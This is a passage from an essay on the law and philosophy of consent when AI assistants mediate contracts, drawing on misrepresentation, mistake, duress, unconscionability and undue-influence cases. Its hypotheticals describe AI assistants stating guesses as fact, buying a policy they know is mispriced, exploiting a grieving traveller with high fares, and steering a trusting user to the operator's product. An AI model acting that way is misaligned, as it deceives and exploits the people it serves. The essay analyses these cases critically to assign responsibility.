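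If an independent company runs the assistant, her position against the insurer is weaker. Under the *Restatement*, a third party's falsehood doesn't make a contract voidable if the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the falsehood, and has given value or relied on the deal. An insurer that has begun to carry the risk would probably qualify for this protection. She would then have to turn to the assistant's provider. Its terms probably disclaim any assurance of quality, as all six sets of chatbot terms described earlier did.

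A false statement about cancellation can do more damage. Suppose the assistant tells her that the old policy will run until the new one starts, when cancelling ends it immediately. She has approved only a cancellation that leaves no gap in her cover. But the old insurer has received what looks like an ordinary notice and can probably treat the policy as over, unless the false information came from its own chatbot.

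Current models still make false statements. In autumn 2026, tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, found large differences in how often leading models guess when they do not know a fact.

The differences between models in how often they guess suggest that a company has some choice about how much guessing its customers face. This should affect whether a court thinks the company took reasonable care. But a model that often guesses when it lacks an answer may still rarely be wrong, because it may have the answer to nearly every question people ask. An assistant that is given the policy document also has an easier task than one relying on its training.

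Guessing might amount to fraud. The *Restatement* counts a statement as fraudulent if the speaker intends it to win agreement but lacks the confidence he implies. A human broker fits that description if he has no idea whether a policy covers floods but says "yes, it does" to close the sale. It is less clear whether the description fits a company that knows its AI sales assistant often presents guesses as facts. Negligence looks like the easier claim, because it doesn't require deciding what the company or the model believed.

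Providers will reply that they warn users about AI mistakes. But the woman can't tell from the warning which answers are false, and if she had to check every answer against the policy, the assistant would save her little work. The warning should probably defeat her claim if the answer was plainly implausible or easy to verify. It should count for much less if she asked a specific question and got a specific answer.

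### When silence counts

In ordinary commerce, it is usually not wrong for a party to stay silent. The classic case is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), which the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) discussed in *Quoine v B2C2*. A racehorse trainer saw a sample of oats and agreed to buy them, thinking they were old when they were new. The English judges said that a seller who merely fails to correct a buyer's mistake about quality has not deceived him, even if the seller knows that the buyer would refuse if he knew the truth.

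A half-truth can count as a false statement, and a party who said something true must correct it if it becomes false before the deal is done. If an assistant quotes a premium on Monday and the premium rises before it asks for approval on Thursday, it should disclose the increase.

The rule in medicine starts from the opposite position. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought that serious harm was unlikely and that women who heard of the risk would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

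The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. What other doctors normally disclose does not settle what the duty requires. A doctor also cannot meet the duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or by routinely collecting her signature on a form, which is more or less what online terms do.

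*Montgomery* was a negligence case. Under English law, a patient who understands in broad terms what the doctor will do has given real consent, so the doctor has not committed battery. Failing to mention a risk is a separate wrong, for which the patient can claim compensation.

The test in *Montgomery* is a useful guide to what an assistant should tell its user, although the case doesn't govern insurance. The second half of the test is the more demanding for AI. A stranger selling a policy may not know that a customer lives near a river, but an assistant that has read her old policy and months of her messages has access to that information. If the new policy excludes floods, the assistant should tell her so even if she never asks. A shortlist or an approval prompt that omits this could mislead her even if everything in it is true.

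### Whose mistake, and whose knowledge

Sometimes a person is wrong about a deal even though nobody misled her. Courts rarely help her, because they judge assent by outward conduct. The main exception is unilateral mistake, where one party is mistaken and the other knows it.

The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows this. If the other party only ought to have known, the contract is voidable, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. English courts doubt that a contract is voidable in this second situation. In both countries, a mistake about the surrounding circumstances does not make a contract void, which is why the trainer's belief about the age of the oats didn't help him.

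B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program written largely by Mr Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when the market was almost empty. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some critical systems, and its market emptied. Its software then closed two customers' positions and bought ether for them at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

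No human on either side knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer, because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and generally does only what its programmer told it to do. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, so that nobody could notice an error and leave a program running to profit from it.

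Boonen had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had not foreseen this chain of events. In any case, the customers' mistake was to assume that the platform would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The majority compared the malfunction to a falsehood that Quoine had told its own customers without B2C2's involvement, and upheld the trades.

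One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. According to the Singapore Law Review's *algorithmic contracts*, he would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would find it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred.

Lord Mance's test looks better suited to assistants that run on language models. Nobody writes a rule telling such an assistant which insurance quote to accept, and its developers often can't explain why it accepted one. Suppose an insurer mistypes a premium as £4 instead of £400. The assistant notes in its log that the price is probably an error, but buys the policy anyway. A court that looked only for a human who knew of the mistake would find nobody, and the user could keep a bargain that no person could honestly have accepted with the same information. Lord Mance's test would release the insurer from the policy.

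The rule can also protect her. Unlike the age of the oats, a policy's coverage is a term of the contract. If she writes "great, so floods are included" to the insurer's chatbot and it sends her straight to the payment page, the insurer has a record of her mistake. It is uncertain whether a court would treat an unread chat log as knowledge, but a company that sells through software has a poor excuse for ignoring what customers tell it.

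### Which falsehoods defeat consent

Many of these rules exist to protect innocent parties on the other side, so even if they bind the woman to a policy, that doesn't show that she consented to it in the moral sense.

*Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty, 2013) defends a demanding view of what moral consent requires. It is about deception that leads to sex, but much of the argument applies to other kinds of consent. Dougherty argues that when we consent, we give up only the rights we intend to give up, and our intentions have limits that we may never state or even think about. Someone who lets a friend bring a dog to her apartment does not intend to admit a rabid one, even if she never thinks about rabies. Dougherty calls a feature a deal-breaker if the person is, all things considered, unwilling to go ahead given that feature. In his example, Aisha has a Chihuahua and knows that her friend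 loathes the breed, so she tells him that her dog is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key to his apartment. Because the dog's breed is a deal-breaker for him, he has not consented to her bringing it in.

Dougherty accepts that an innocent mistake can invalidate consent just as knowingly keeping quiet can. In one example, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. If Candace had known both facts and kept quiet, Courtney's consent would have been invalid. Dougherty holds that the validity of Courtney's consent depends on Courtney's mind, not on what Candace knows. So her consent is also invalid in the innocent case, although Candace's ignorance fully excuses Candace.

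On this view, it makes no difference to the woman's consent whether the statement about flood cover was a lie, a careless error or a model's guess, because she never authorized a switch to a policy without flood cover. One objection is that people have countless deal-breakers, many unspoken, so nobody could be sure of having permission for anything. Dougherty replies that people can ask more questions when the stakes are high, and that property law may protect those who relied on an agreement in good faith. The *Restatement* gives similar protection to the innocent insurer.

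Several philosophers defend narrower accounts. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, accept Dougherty's verdict on lies but not his explanation, because they think he conflates what the other party must disclose with what the consenting person must understand. Jubb's *Consent and Deception* argues that some deceptions matter less than others and need not seriously undermine consent. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue in *Not What I Agreed To* that the deceived person's consent may be valid, but for something other than what happened. They rely on the conventional meaning of what people agree to, so they can treat a white lie differently from a substitution of one act for another.

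Dougherty's later survey, *Deception and Consent*, sorts many of these positions by where they start. Some start with the duties of the person seeking consent, so a false belief matters when that person caused it by breaching a duty. This fits the common intuition that a lie is worse than an accident, but it requires specifying which duties count. Others start with what the consenting person must be aware of, so it doesn't matter how she came to be wrong.

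Neither approach fits every AI case. If the woman told her assistant that flood cover was a condition, the deal-breaker view seems right, because she explicitly limited her permission and the assistant went beyond it. If she never mentioned floods, it is harder to say that she authorized nothing, and what her assistant should have told her matters more. Applying either approach to the insurance contract itself needs care, because Dougherty's survey covers only permissions, not agreements that create obligations.

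### What most people think

Philosophers and judges generally assume that a serious lie defeats consent. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) found that most Americans it surveyed disagree. In one scenario, Marvin is considering optional ankle surgery and would refuse if he had to pay for it. His doctor knows his insurance won't cover it but tells him it will, and Marvin agrees to the surgery. Ninety-seven participants rated how much Marvin had consented on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 67, and 35% gave 100. When a seller lied to homebuyers about termites, the average rating was 73. A nationally representative sample of 231 people gave similar answers in scenarios about sex, surgery, police searches, research and contracts.

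Participants did not approve of the liars or treat every yes as consent. In one experiment, they rated on a seven-point scale whether sex was consensual. The average rating was 5.46 when a man had lied about being married, but 3.92 when he had got the woman very drunk and 3.15 when he had threatened to reveal a secret.

Participants did think some lies defeated consent, but not necessarily the lies that mattered most to the victim. In one scenario, a man buys something only to earn reward points for a trip to Europe and plans to give the item away. A clerk lies either about which item he is ordering or about whether he will get the points. Across this and two similar scenarios, with 604 participants in total, people saw less consent when the lie was about the thing itself, even though the victim cared less about that. This is much like the old legal distinction between fraud about the act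 and fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it. One possible explanation is that lies about the "essence" of an act undermine consent more, but that essence is hard to define. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that testing this explanation requires a measure of essence that doesn't itself rely on ideas about consent.

If people apply the same intuition to AI, many would probably say the woman consented to her new policy, because a home policy without flood cover is still a home policy. They might not say so if the assistant had bought pet insurance. Sommers tested only deliberate lies, so we don't know how people judge an AI's mistakes.

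These results don't show that deceived people really consent, because participants gave little weight to what the victim cared about, and consent exists largely to protect that. People who share the participants' intuition may not complain when they are deceived. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found that fine print consumers never read harms them later, when they discover that they were deceived. A company that hears few complaints about its assistant's errors should not conclude that its customers accepted them.

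### Consenting to a system that nobody can explain

A more sweeping argument would make all consent to the use of modern AI systems invalid. Consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, and even the developers of large AI models can't fully explain how the models produce their answers. If the developers don't understand a system, the argument goes, its users certainly don't.

Patients can validly consent to a drug even when no one fully understands how it works. Researchers still disagree about the mechanisms of lithium, which treats bipolar disorder, and of general anesthetics, although doctors have used both for decades. Patients need to know what the drug is likely to do to them, how often it causes harm, what the alternatives are and what remains uncertain. *Montgomery* required disclosure of risks and alternatives, which a patient can weigh without understanding the chemistry. Volunteers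 in early drug trials can consent even when many of the effects are unknown, if the researchers tell them so.

The reply defeats the argument as stated, because not knowing how something works is different from not knowing what it will do. But it helps AI providers only if they can give users the kind of information that doctors give patients. Lithium is the same substance every time, and doctors have watched its effects in many patients. A provider may update its assistant every few months and let people use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Knowing how often the assistant guesses on general knowledge questions does little to predict how often it will misread a flood exclusion. If the provider doesn't know how often that happens, it can say so and let users decide whether to take the risk, but then it shouldn't advertise the assistant as a reliable way to buy insurance.

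Disclosure may also fail when people understand it. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that people may be unable to act on what they know about social robots, because the robots' lifelike behavior triggers social responses that are hard to resist. In experiments they describe, robots led people to pour orange juice on a plant or take a wrong turn during an evacuation. People tend to react more strongly to a physical robot than to a character on a screen, so the effect may be weaker for a text assistant. But a user who has read that her assistant sometimes guesses may still believe its confident answers.

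## Pressure and the lack of a real alternative

A person who knows what she is agreeing to may still have no real chance to refuse. Suppose the company behind a woman's AI assistant tells her, truthfully and plainly, that it will delete the insurance documents she has stored with it unless she accepts new terms by Friday. She reads the terms, dislikes them and clicks "I accept" because she has no other copies.

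### When pressure amounts to duress

The law deals with this kind of complaint under the heading of duress. The UK Supreme Court set out the elements in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). A person who wants to undo a contract must show that:

1. the other side made an illegitimate threat or applied illegitimate pressure;
2. this caused her to agree; and
3. if the pressure was economic, she had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

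A person who says she was pressured into agreeing doesn't have to show that she lost control of her will. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has made a sensible choice, and the legal objection is to how the robber got him to make it.

The leading case on causation is *Barton v Armstrong*, decided in 1973 by the Privy Council, a London court that then heard some appeals from Australia. Barton, the managing director of a property company, signed a deed under which the company would pay Armstrong, its chairman, $140,000 and Barton would buy his shares for $180,000. Armstrong had threatened to have Barton murdered, but Barton also had business reasons for wanting Armstrong out of the company. The Australian courts upheld the deed because Barton had not proved that he would have refused to sign without the threats. The Privy Council released him because the threats were one of his reasons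 for signing, even if he might have signed anyway. It held that Armstrong had to prove the threats had contributed nothing to Barton's decision.

The rule is harder to satisfy for economic pressure, which must be a "significant cause" of the agreement. This difference could decide cases because many people who accept AI tools under pressure have mixed motives. An accountant's firm might threaten to withhold her pay unless she lets an AI company record her calls, but she might also think the recordings will save her time. A court would have to decide how much the threat contributed to her agreement.

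### Threats to do something lawful

AI companies mostly put pressure on customers by lawful means, such as raising a price or ending a service. *Times Travel* shows that English contract law gives customers little help against such pressure.

Times Travel was a Birmingham travel agent that sold almost nothing but tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline flying there directly from the UK. The two sides disagreed over unpaid commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end their contract and cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agent out of business. The airline offered a new contract under which the agent gave up its claims to past commission. The agent signed it after the airline refused to let one of the agent's directors take a draft away to get legal advice.

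The trial judge later found that the airline had owed much of the money but had genuinely believed it did not owe the largest part. Everyone accepted that the agent had signed because of the pressure and had no reasonable alternative. The agent still lost, because the airline had a legal right to do everything it threatened and the UK Supreme Court did not consider its conduct reprehensible enough to be illegitimate. Lord Hodge, for the majority, wrote that English law has no general doctrine of unequal bargaining power and no general duty to negotiate in good faith. On his view, a monopoly supplier may impose harsh terms, and it is for Parliament to regulate this.

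Lord Hodge found only two situations in which English courts had set contracts aside because of lawful threats. In one, someone uses knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit, as when a bank implied to a father that his son might be prosecuted for forgery unless the father took on the debt. In the other, someone who already faces a legal claim uses disreputable means to put the claimant in a vulnerable position and force her to give up the claim. The owners of the ship *Cenk K* did this after breaking a contract to carry scrap metal to China. They promised a substitute ship and full compensation, waited until the customer had no time to find another ship, and then offered the substitute only if the customer waived its claims.

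Lord Burrows agreed with the result but proposed a different test. He would treat a lawful threat as illegitimate if the party making it had deliberately created or increased the other side's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe in its own demand.

A design studio that has built its work around one AI provider is in much the same position as the travel agent. Suppose the provider gives 30 days' notice that it will close the studio's account unless the studio accepts new terms, including a waiver of refunds it is owed for past outages. If the contract lets the provider end it on 30 days' notice, an English court would probably enforce the waiver. The studio would have a much better case if it had paid for a fixed year, because the provider would then be threatening to break a contract, which is the standard example of economic duress. Its case would also be better if the provider had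 promised a tool for moving its projects elsewhere, stalled until the deadline and then demanded the waiver, as in the *Cenk K* case.

American law may be more favorable to the studio. The *Restatement* treats a threat as improper if it breaches the duty of good faith that American law implies in contracts. The UK Supreme Court accepted that courts in countries with such a duty may be more willing to allow these claims.

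The provider may be free to stop comparing policies for the woman, but it has a much weaker claim to destroy the documents she entrusted to it. European data protection law also gives her a right to a copy of her personal data. If the provider let her download everything and leave, she would have an alternative, and her choice would be closer to an ordinary decision about whether to keep using a product.

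### How to tell a threat from an offer

A threat usually takes away options and an offer adds them, so it seems obvious that only threats can undermine consent. Telling the two apart requires a baseline, the situation with which we compare the proposal, because a threat makes someone worse off than they would be in that situation. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces the focus on baselines in modern philosophy to an essay Robert Nozick published in 1969.

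Suppose an AI provider has been training its models on customers' private files without the legal right to, and will continue unless customers accept a new term. It proposes to stop for any customer who agrees to take all future disputes to arbitration. This is an offer if the baseline is what will happen anyway, because customers who refuse are no worse off than before and those who accept gain some privacy. But it is a threat if the baseline is how the provider ought to treat its customers, because those who refuse will continue to be wronged.

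Nozick's own example was a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. Nozick thought that when what is expected to happen differs from what morally should happen, the baseline is whichever of the two the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all and the customers would prefer no training, so both proposals are threats.

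What people are used to is often a poor baseline for telling a threat from an offer. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) presents Harry Frankfurt's counterexample of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer. Similarly, an AI company that doubles its subscription price hasn't threatened customers merely because they relied on the old price, but it may have if it had promised to keep that price for a year.

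Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), mainly used a moral baseline, which compares a proposal with what the recipient is entitled to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepted that several baselines can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. This seems right, but people who disagree about what an AI provider owes its users will also disagree about whether it has threatened them, and calling its proposal "coercive" won't settle the argument.

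### Paying to keep one's data

"Pay or consent" offers are hard to classify because they involve two baselines. A company offers its service free to users who let it use their data and charges a fee to those who don't. The fee looks like an ordinary price, because nobody is entitled to a free social network. It also looks like a charge for exercising a right, because people are entitled to decide how companies use their personal data.

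The main European ruling is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from other sites and apps without their voluntary consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company's dominant position is an important factor in whether consent is valid but doesn't by itself invalidate it, and that the company must prove the consent was free. Users must be able to keep using the service if they refuse data uses it doesn't need, so the company should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

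Meta relied on those words. In November 2023 it began to offer Europeans a choice between accepting personalized advertising and paying €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone. The European Data Protection Board said in April 2024 that large platforms would usually not obtain valid consent if these were the only two choices. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalized but equivalent service to people who refuse to have their data combined. The fine covered March to November 2024, after which Meta added a free version with less personalized ads. In December 2025 Meta promised to give users a clearer choice between full and limited personalization from January 2026, and the Commission said it would then gather evidence on how the choice worked.

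So European enforcement has moved toward requiring a third option, in which a user who refuses consent loses some personalization but pays nothing. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies the Commission has designated, but the GDPR's consent rules apply much more widely. An AI provider might offer a free plan that trains on chats and a plan at €20 a month that doesn't. If €20 is roughly what it costs to run the assistant, the user is mostly paying for the assistant. If the provider also sells the same assistant for €5 to users who allow training, the other €15 is the price of refusing, and it is hard to say that a user with little money chose the cheaper plan freely.

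### Unfair bargains without a threat

A company can also take advantage of someone's weak position without threatening her. The doctrine of unconscionability covers some of these cases, and the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada read it broadly in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020).

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. To start work, he had to accept a standard contract that required disputes to go to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process cost US$14,500 in fees, most of his annual income, and the contract did not mention the amount. In 2017 he began a class action in Ontario, claiming that Uber had broken employment standards law. Uber asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands.

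The majority held the clause invalid because it met two conditions, unequal bargaining power and an "improvident" bargain. The Supreme Court of Canada defined unequal bargaining power as one party's inability to adequately protect its own interests when making the contract. This can happen because the weaker party is desperate, like a ship's captain who needs rescue at sea, or because only the stronger party can realistically understand the terms. Heller could not negotiate, and a person in his position could not be expected to know what the clause would cost him. A bargain is improvident if it unduly favors the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one. Heller's right to sue was worth very little because using it would cost him a year's income.

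Uber had argued for a stricter test that would have required Heller to show that the company knowingly exploited him. The majority rejected this test because accidental exploitation hurts the weaker party as much as deliberate exploitation.

This point could matter for AI systems that set prices or terms. For example, a traveler might tell an airline's AI sales agent that her father is dying and she must fly tonight. The system has learned that customers who write such things will pay more, so it quotes four times the usual fare. Nobody at the airline knows about her or decided to exploit grief. On the Canadian majority's approach, she has a plausible case because she was desperate and the price was far above the market. Her case is less promising under English law, which requires the stronger party to have exploited a weakness in a morally culpable way. A court would have to decide whose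 culpability counts.

The Supreme Court of Canada was not unanimous. Justice Brown thought that the majority had made unconscionability too broad and too vague. He would have struck down the clause because it denied Heller access to justice, whatever the balance of power. Justice Côté, in dissent, would have held Heller to arbitration as long as Uber advanced the fees. Brown's approach has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a flaw in Heller's consent, so it would still work against a clause that a driver had read and understood. His concern resembles Radin's worry that companies can cancel legal rights by contract.

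Courts judge the fairness of a bargain as it stood when the parties made it, so a contract does not become unconscionable because it turns out badly. But accepting an AI provider's new terms creates a new agreement, and a court applying the Canadian test could consider how much users have come to depend on the service since signing up. A clause that might be tolerable when someone first tries an app might be unconscionable if she is asked to accept it once she has three years of client records there.

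### Whether need itself coerces

None of these rules treats poverty or need as enough to invalidate consent. Robert Hale, an American law professor (not the judge in *Dunhill v Burgin*), argued in 1923 that need does at least make ordinary bargains coercive. His argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* runs roughly as follows:

1. To own a factory is to have a legal right to keep others out of it, and the state enforces this right by force.
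2. Someone who owns little must get money from people who own more, on terms they will accept, or go without what she needs.
3. The law therefore gives owners a power to make her accept their terms by threatening to withhold what they own.
4. This power is coercive, even though each owner acts within his rights.

Hale thought that workers coerce owners too, by withholding their labor. His argument implies that we can't defend the terms of a job just by pointing out that the worker accepted them, because the law helped determine how badly she needed the job. But he didn't mean "coercion" as a criticism, so the argument doesn't imply that employment contracts are invalid.

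On Wertheimer's view, consent can be valid even when a person has no acceptable alternative. A patient with a gangrenous leg may have to choose between amputation and death, but her consent to the amputation is still valid. It would be cruel to let surgeons operate only on people who could manage without the operation. Wertheimer holds that coercion normally requires a wrongful proposal as well as the lack of an acceptable alternative, and the surgeon does nothing wrong by offering to operate.

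Matt Zwolinski's *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) raises a further objection to Hale. If enforcing a right to exclude is coercive, then a person who refuses to give up a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. Hale could accept this, since he was not criticizing anyone, but then "coercion" no longer distinguishes the arrangements we should worry about. Zwolinski also rejects the common libertarian reply that market exchange is voluntary by definition, because it assumes that existing property rights are just. He would first ask whether one party's power has in fact restricted another's options, then judge how serious the restriction is by the importance of the lost options, the remaining alternatives and how direct the compulsion is.

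*Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) takes a position between Hale's and Wertheimer's. It discusses a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation. Nozick denied that the wage offer coerces her, because the employer acts within his rights. Zimmerman objected that this makes coercion an essentially moral idea, and proposed asking whether the employer is preventing her from having a feasible better alternative. On that view, merely offering work to someone in need is different from helping to keep her in need.

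Suppose a call center tells a worker that, starting Monday, an AI system will suggest her replies and score her calls, and that anyone who objects can leave. She agrees because she has rent to pay.

On Hale's view, the employee is under real pressure, and her agreement is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair. The natural remedy is to improve her bargaining position, for example through a union, better unemployment benefits or limits on monitoring. On Wertheimer's view, her need for the job doesn't invalidate her consent if the employer has a right to make this demand. The answer changes in the European Union if the system also infers her emotions from her voice, because the AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. The employer would then be threatening to dismiss her for refusing something it had no right to ask for. On Zimmerman's view, it would matter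 if the employer and its local rivals had all agreed to require the same system, since she might otherwise have found a job without it.

Wertheimer's approach seems better for judging whether her consent is valid, since Hale's argument applies to nearly every job and doesn't distinguish between the suggested replies and the emotion recognition. But Hale's argument is a good reason for the employer not to say that its staff "chose" the system.

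### Required AI at work, at school and in public offices

An employer often doesn't need a worker's specific consent to a new tool, because her contract already lets the employer give reasonable instructions about how to do the work. If the employer makes her click "I agree" anyway, the click may prove that she saw the policy, but it adds little to the employer's authority.

A worker needs more protection when her employer asks for something beyond the job, such as a signed promise to pay for any errors in the AI system's output. *Stott v Merit Investment Corp*, an Ontario case that the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Times Travel*, is similar. A manager at an investment firm confronted an employee without warning and required him to sign an agreement to cover a client's debt to the firm. The employee had no time to think or see a lawyer, and he reasonably feared for his job. The court would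 have found economic duress, but he lost because he had later acted as though the agreement was binding. A worker who signs under pressure and then says nothing for a year may lose her claim for the same reason.

Consent from people in weak positions is less likely to be valid under data protection law. European regulators consider employees' consent to data processing unlikely to be free in most cases, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, contain a similar warning about consent given to public authorities. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a high school tested facial recognition on 22 students to record attendance. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held it invalid because the students depended on the school.

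A school or public office may still have another legal basis for using the system, such as a public task set out in law. Relying on that basis is more honest than asking for consent when people can't refuse.

People usually have the fewest alternatives when they deal with public offices. Someone who dislikes her bank's chatbot can change banks, but someone applying for disability benefits has only one place to apply. If the office sends every application through an AI system, her use of it shows only that she needs the money. An option to deal with a human official would make her choice real if it took about as long and gave her the same chance of success. If it took six months longer, few people who need the benefit to buy food could wait that long.

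### Requests that people are free to refuse

Many employers and schools will say that their AI tools are optional. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) gives some reason to doubt how much saying so helps. The paper looks at American law on police searches, which allows an officer without a warrant to search a person who voluntarily agrees. Judges have to decide whether someone in that position would have felt free to refuse.

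In the first experiment, an experimenter in a laboratory asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take the phones out of the room and "check for some things". Another 100 students sat in the same laboratory and only imagined the request.

| | Share who handed over the phone, or predicted it |
|---|---|
| Students who received the request | 97% |
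| Students predicting their own response | 28% |
| Students predicting what a reasonable person would do | 14% |

The students who received the request also felt less free to refuse than the others expected to feel. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 3.3, while the others predicted 4.1. Although nobody had threatened them, most handed over the phone without hesitating, and only three refused.

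In a second experiment, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Most of them understood this, but 83% of the group still handed over their phones, compared with 90% of the students who weren't told. Among the 105 students asked for their phones, the difference was not statistically significant, though a modest effect remains possible. Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure is social and that information does little to relieve it.

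People also comply at high rates outside the laboratory. Los Angeles police records from six months in 2006 show that 16,225 of 16,228 drivers agreed when officers asked to search them, while people who could earn a bonus for an accurate guess estimated the share at about 65% on average. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) extended the research to other kinds of search and other groups of people.

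This shows that outsiders are bad at judging how free a person feels when someone is standing in front of her waiting for an answer. None of it amounts to duress, since a polite request isn't a threat, and some of the students who complied probably trusted the university and didn't mind. A manager who opens a meeting with "Does anyone mind if the AI takes notes?" is likely to hear no objection and to take the silence as stronger agreement than it is. An employer could learn more by asking each person privately beforehand and making sure the manager never sees who refused.

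In the experiments, a person made the request, so the results may not apply to a consent box on a screen. People may find it easier to refuse software because it can't look disappointed. But an employee who gets the request from software may still wonder whether her manager will see her answer.

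## Trust, dependence and undue influence

People often agree to something because a person they trust has recommended it. Suppose the woman in the insurance example has let one assistant handle her bills for two years. It has saved her money, and she has stopped comparing its suggestions with anyone else's. The assistant then recommends a home policy sold by the company that runs it. She reads the terms, understands them and buys the policy. Nobody lied to her or threatened her, so she can't rely on misrepresentation or duress. Her complaint, if she has one, is that the company took advantage of her trust.

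English law treats this complaint as one of undue influence. The leading judgment is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts. The wives later said that they had signed because of their husbands' undue influence. All the judges supported Lord Nicholls's account of the law.

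### How the intention was produced

Lord Nicholls started from an 1807 judgment in which Lord Eldon asked "how the intention was produced". A court can accept that a wife meant to sign and still examine what led her to do it. If someone used unacceptable means to get her agreement, the court will not treat it as an expression of her free will.

Undue influence takes two forms. One is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, which now overlaps heavily with duress. The other is abuse of a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another. This can happen without any visible pressure, because someone who trusts another person to look after her affairs may agree to whatever he proposes. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father who was short of money got his inexperienced children to pledge their future share of family property as security for his debts. The children won even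 though the judge found no direct evidence that he had pressed them.

They could win because courts accept indirect proof of undue influence. The person who complains normally has to show that:

1. she trusted the other party with her financial affairs, or he had gained some other kind of ascendancy over her; and
2. the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily account for it.

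Once she has shown both, the other party has to produce evidence that he behaved fairly. If he can't, the court will usually infer that he abused his influence. Only the burden of producing evidence shifts, and the court still decides on all the evidence whether she has proved her case.

In some relationships, including those of parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law presumes that one party has influence over the other. Someone challenging a transaction must still point to something about it that needs explaining. Lord Nicholls observed that without this requirement, the law would presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. He also thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily need explaining, since the couple usually depend on the same income. A husband may even exaggerate his business's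 prospects a little. But if his wife relies on him to make the major financial decisions and he puts his own interests ahead of hers, he has abused her trust.

Lord Nicholls added that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under undue influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), on which he relied, a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of obedience and gave the order almost everything she owned. She knew what she was giving away, but the Court of Appeal thought she could have recovered what remained of it, because she had been under the influence of the order's head and had no independent advice. Undue influence makes a transaction voidable, and the right to set it aside can be lost through delay. She lost her case because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood before she sued.

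### When a third party has to check

In the *Etridge* cases, any undue influence came from the husbands, but the banks were enforcing the agreements. A party who deals in good faith, like the innocent insurer discussed earlier, is usually safe from the effects of someone else's misconduct. English law makes an exception for guarantees. A person who guarantees a relative's debt takes on a serious liability and usually gets nothing in return, and the lender can see this. So if the relationship between guarantor and debtor is not commercial, the lender must take reasonable steps to make sure the guarantor understands the risk. If it doesn't, and the debtor did use undue influence, the guarantor can have the agreement set aside.

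The rule applies beyond married couples. The House of Lords cited a case in which a junior employee gave an unlimited guarantee for her employer's overdraft, secured on her flat.

A bank doesn't have to investigate whether a husband has bullied his wife. Lord Nicholls thought that such questioning would be intrusive and expensive and would often settle nothing. The bank can instead ask the wife to choose a solicitor, send that solicitor the financial details and wait for written confirmation that he has advised her. It must tell her directly that the purpose is to stop her from disputing the agreement later. The solicitor should meet her without her husband and, in plain language:

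- explain the documents and what could happen to her, including losing her home or becoming bankrupt;
- discuss how serious the risk is, given the size of the debt, her own means and the bank's power to lend more without asking her;
- state clearly that the decision is hers alone; and
- ask whether she wants to go ahead or would prefer him to negotiate.

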